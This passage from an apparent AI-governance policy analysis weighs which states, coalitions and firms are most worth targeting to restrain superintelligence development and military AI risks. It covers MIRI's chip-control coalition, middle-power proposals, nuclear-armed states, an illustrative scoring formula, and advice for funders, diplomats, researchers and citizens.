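MIRI argues that a halt to the development of superintelligence could work without every country joining, as long as the coalition controls the chips, the plants that make them and the large data centres. It names two hardware suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, as key members alongside the United States and China. Outsiders would have trouble catching up, because their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete and they could not buy more. MIRI would also forbid citizens of member states to help banned projects abroad, so that researchers could not continue the work by moving.

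This argument strongly supports including the suppliers in a coalition, but only weakly supports starting with them. MIRI's own plan needs both great powers early, since one designs most of the chips and the other is trying to build a separate supply chain. Starting with suppliers also does nothing about nuclear missiles or cheap drones.

The case for ranking **all nine nuclear-armed states** at the top is strong. Nuclear weapons are the only weapons on the list that could kill hundreds of millions of people today, and any of the nine governments could use them. Each government can also improve its own warning and command procedures without waiting for the others. No prominent organisation seems to have published such a ranking. The UN General Assembly came closest in December 2025, when it called for human control of every nuclear command system.

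Adding Pakistan to the formula shows what this view gets right. Suppose its influence is 5 on fast crises, 3 on second-strike forces, 2 on cheap weapons and 0 on the rest, with a C of 5 per cent and an R of 0.9 because few outsiders work on AI in its nuclear command. With the starting weights it scores

(0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 2) × 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 ≈ 10

which is level with Russia. With the weights that favour nuclear escalation it scores 16, slightly above Russia. These numbers are as illustrative as the others, but they suggest that someone who worries mainly about nuclear war should not simply go to the largest arsenals. The weakness of the view is access, since North Korea rarely lets anyone in, and Israel and India avoid the subject.

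*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a coalition of countries other than the superpowers sign a binding agreement. Members would stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, all members would impose the same penalties together, from sanctions to complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population.

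The population condition is harder to meet than it looks. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of the world's output but only about 740 million of its 8.1 billion people:

740 ÷ 8,100 ≈ 9 per cent

The plan would need India or several other large developing countries, and India has shown little interest in binding rules on military AI. The best argument for the plan is that superpowers may never stop racing on their own, and countries with no chance of winning have strong reasons to want the race stopped.

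The best reply is Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which criticises a plan of this kind from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI. Leicht argues that every member would gain by leaving the coalition and making its own deal with Washington. He accepts that countries with important parts of the chip supply chain have leverage, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

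Leicht would rather see middle powers protect themselves against the misuse of AI and the loss of jobs to it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their economies and governments. According to Tom Reed on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Leicht has also told an interviewer that allied democracies should pool about $500 billion over four years to build their own leading models. That might make those countries safer from American pressure, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

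Three less ambitious plans for coalitions couldn't stop a superpower, but they are easier to defend because they don't require any member to ruin its economy. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting left behind* suggests that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States against China and ask for something in return. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends strengthening a network through which the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others already share information about AI risks. CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* argues that middle powers should continue the REAIM summits on military AI whatever the United States and China do.

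The case for Washington and Beijing is the strongest of the four because it holds under all three sets of weights. The case for the other nuclear powers is better than its limited published support suggests. Suppliers deserve attention mainly when a particular decision is pending. A coalition of middle powers can do useful work but probably cannot restrain either superpower.

### What a funder should conclude

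A funder can work on several countries at once and should hedge. Dividing $10 million in proportion to the starting scores would put about $3.6 million into work on the United States, $2.3 million into China, $1.9 million into Taiwan, $1 million into Russia, $700,000 into the Netherlands and $500,000 into Malaysia. This limits the damage if the scores are wrong, although a different division would be better if they are right.

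What money can achieve also differs by state. In Washington it can pay for experts who help Congress question the Pentagon. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* argues that military AI may be more tractable there than AI safety in general, because officials already care about national security. China and Russia both restrict foreign-funded organisations, so a funder will achieve more with them through unofficial meetings, often called Track II dialogues, held in a third country. These meetings are cheap, and Lerner describes the cost as coffee, pastries and conference rooms.

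### What a diplomat should conclude

A diplomat's influence depends on what their government can offer, so the general ranking of states matters less than the next decision. For example, in late November 2026 the Dutch trade minister planned to ask other EU trade ministers to help remove the MATCH Act from the American defence bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Now that congressional leaders have agreed to include the act, Dutch diplomats may achieve more by lobbying the officials who would decide which repairs to allow.

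A diplomat trying to organise a ban should approach the supplier whose refusal to join would damage it most. For etching tools, that is Japan, once the United States has acted. For EUV machines, no other supplier is needed, so the aim is to keep the Dutch ban in place. A diplomat from a country with no such supplier can still help by hosting talks that the United States and China would find awkward to hold at home.

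### What a researcher should conclude

The most useful research would replace the guesses for C and R with evidence. Historians could sample past campaigns on arms control and exports, including the forgotten failures, and count how often policy changed. Researchers could also look for evidence of government pressure in company documents. Governments often get what they want by threatening to cut off a supply, and a threat that works does not appear in trade figures. Clayton and colleagues therefore used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for mentions of such pressure. They found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research at home, and that Western firms mostly said they were complying.

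Researchers should also ask which mistakes governments could undo. Barnett sorts the ways of losing control over AI development by how reversible they are. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind later. Getting scattered chips back under control would be difficult, and withdrawing a dangerous model after its release would be almost impossible. The formula leaves out reversibility, so a state whose decisions are hard to reverse deserves study earlier than its score suggests.

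### What a citizen of a small supplier state should conclude

For a Dutch or Taiwanese citizen, the best place to start is usually at home, even though the United States has a much higher score. The scores are based on the same effort in every country, but a citizen has a vote and knows the language and the politicians in only one. Ten Dutch members of parliament were enough to put forward a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to reject the MATCH Act's reach over foreign companies. *Two ways non U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* similarly recommends national policy work and public research on the technical side of governance.

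A citizen should separate the question of whether Washington may dictate Dutch export policy from the question of whether the Netherlands should sell a particular machine to China. Someone can reject American pressure and still want the Dutch ban on EUV sales to continue. Whether to sell to China will eventually matter less. In an EA Forum discussion, *Argument against impact EU is not an AI superpower*, one participant expects Europe's influence through ASML to decline as others try to make their own chips.

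### Whether to work on firms instead

One objection is that attention should be divided among firms rather than states, since Nvidia designs chips, TSMC makes them and ASML makes the machines TSMC uses. Companies decide who gets scarce products first, on what terms and with what software. Nvidia has changed American policy more than most governments have.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, model when a great power should put pressure on foreign firms and when on their government. Suppose that ten telephone companies in a small country use Huawei's equipment. Each gains 1 from it, plus 0.5 for every other company that uses it, because a bigger network is more useful:

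1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 each, or 55 in total

The United States threatens to cut off supplies worth 4 to each of ten companies. A company that expects the other nine to give in would gain only 1 by holding out, less than the 4 it would lose, so it gives in too. The government refuses because it considers the whole country, which would gain 55 if every company held out and lose supplies worth 40. Pressure on firms therefore works better when each firm ignores its effect on the others.

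Suppose the United States could also cut off car parts worth 30. Threatening the car makers would be pointless, because they don't use Huawei's equipment. But their government would have to compare 55 with 70, and would tell the telephone companies to stop using it. Pressuring a government works better than pressuring firms when most of a great power's leverage is over firms that don't use the equipment.

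The paper mentions ASML as a case where Washington could put pressure on either the Dutch government or the company. Because ASML is a single company, Washington cannot exploit competition among many small ones, but it has great leverage over ASML because the company depends on American parts. That may be why the MATCH Act starts with allied governments and falls back on rules that bind the companies directly.

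Firms are worth approaching when they can act within existing law and have no close competitor. Nvidia can require location tracking on its own chips, and TSMC can check who owns its customers. When a firm does have a competitor, a buyer it refuses can go there instead, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A Japanese ban on etching tools has the same weakness.

Only a state can make most of the decisions that bear on nuclear war. A company can refuse to sell software for a warning system, but it cannot take missiles off alert, keep nuclear launchers apart from conventional ones or promise not to strike near another country's command centres.
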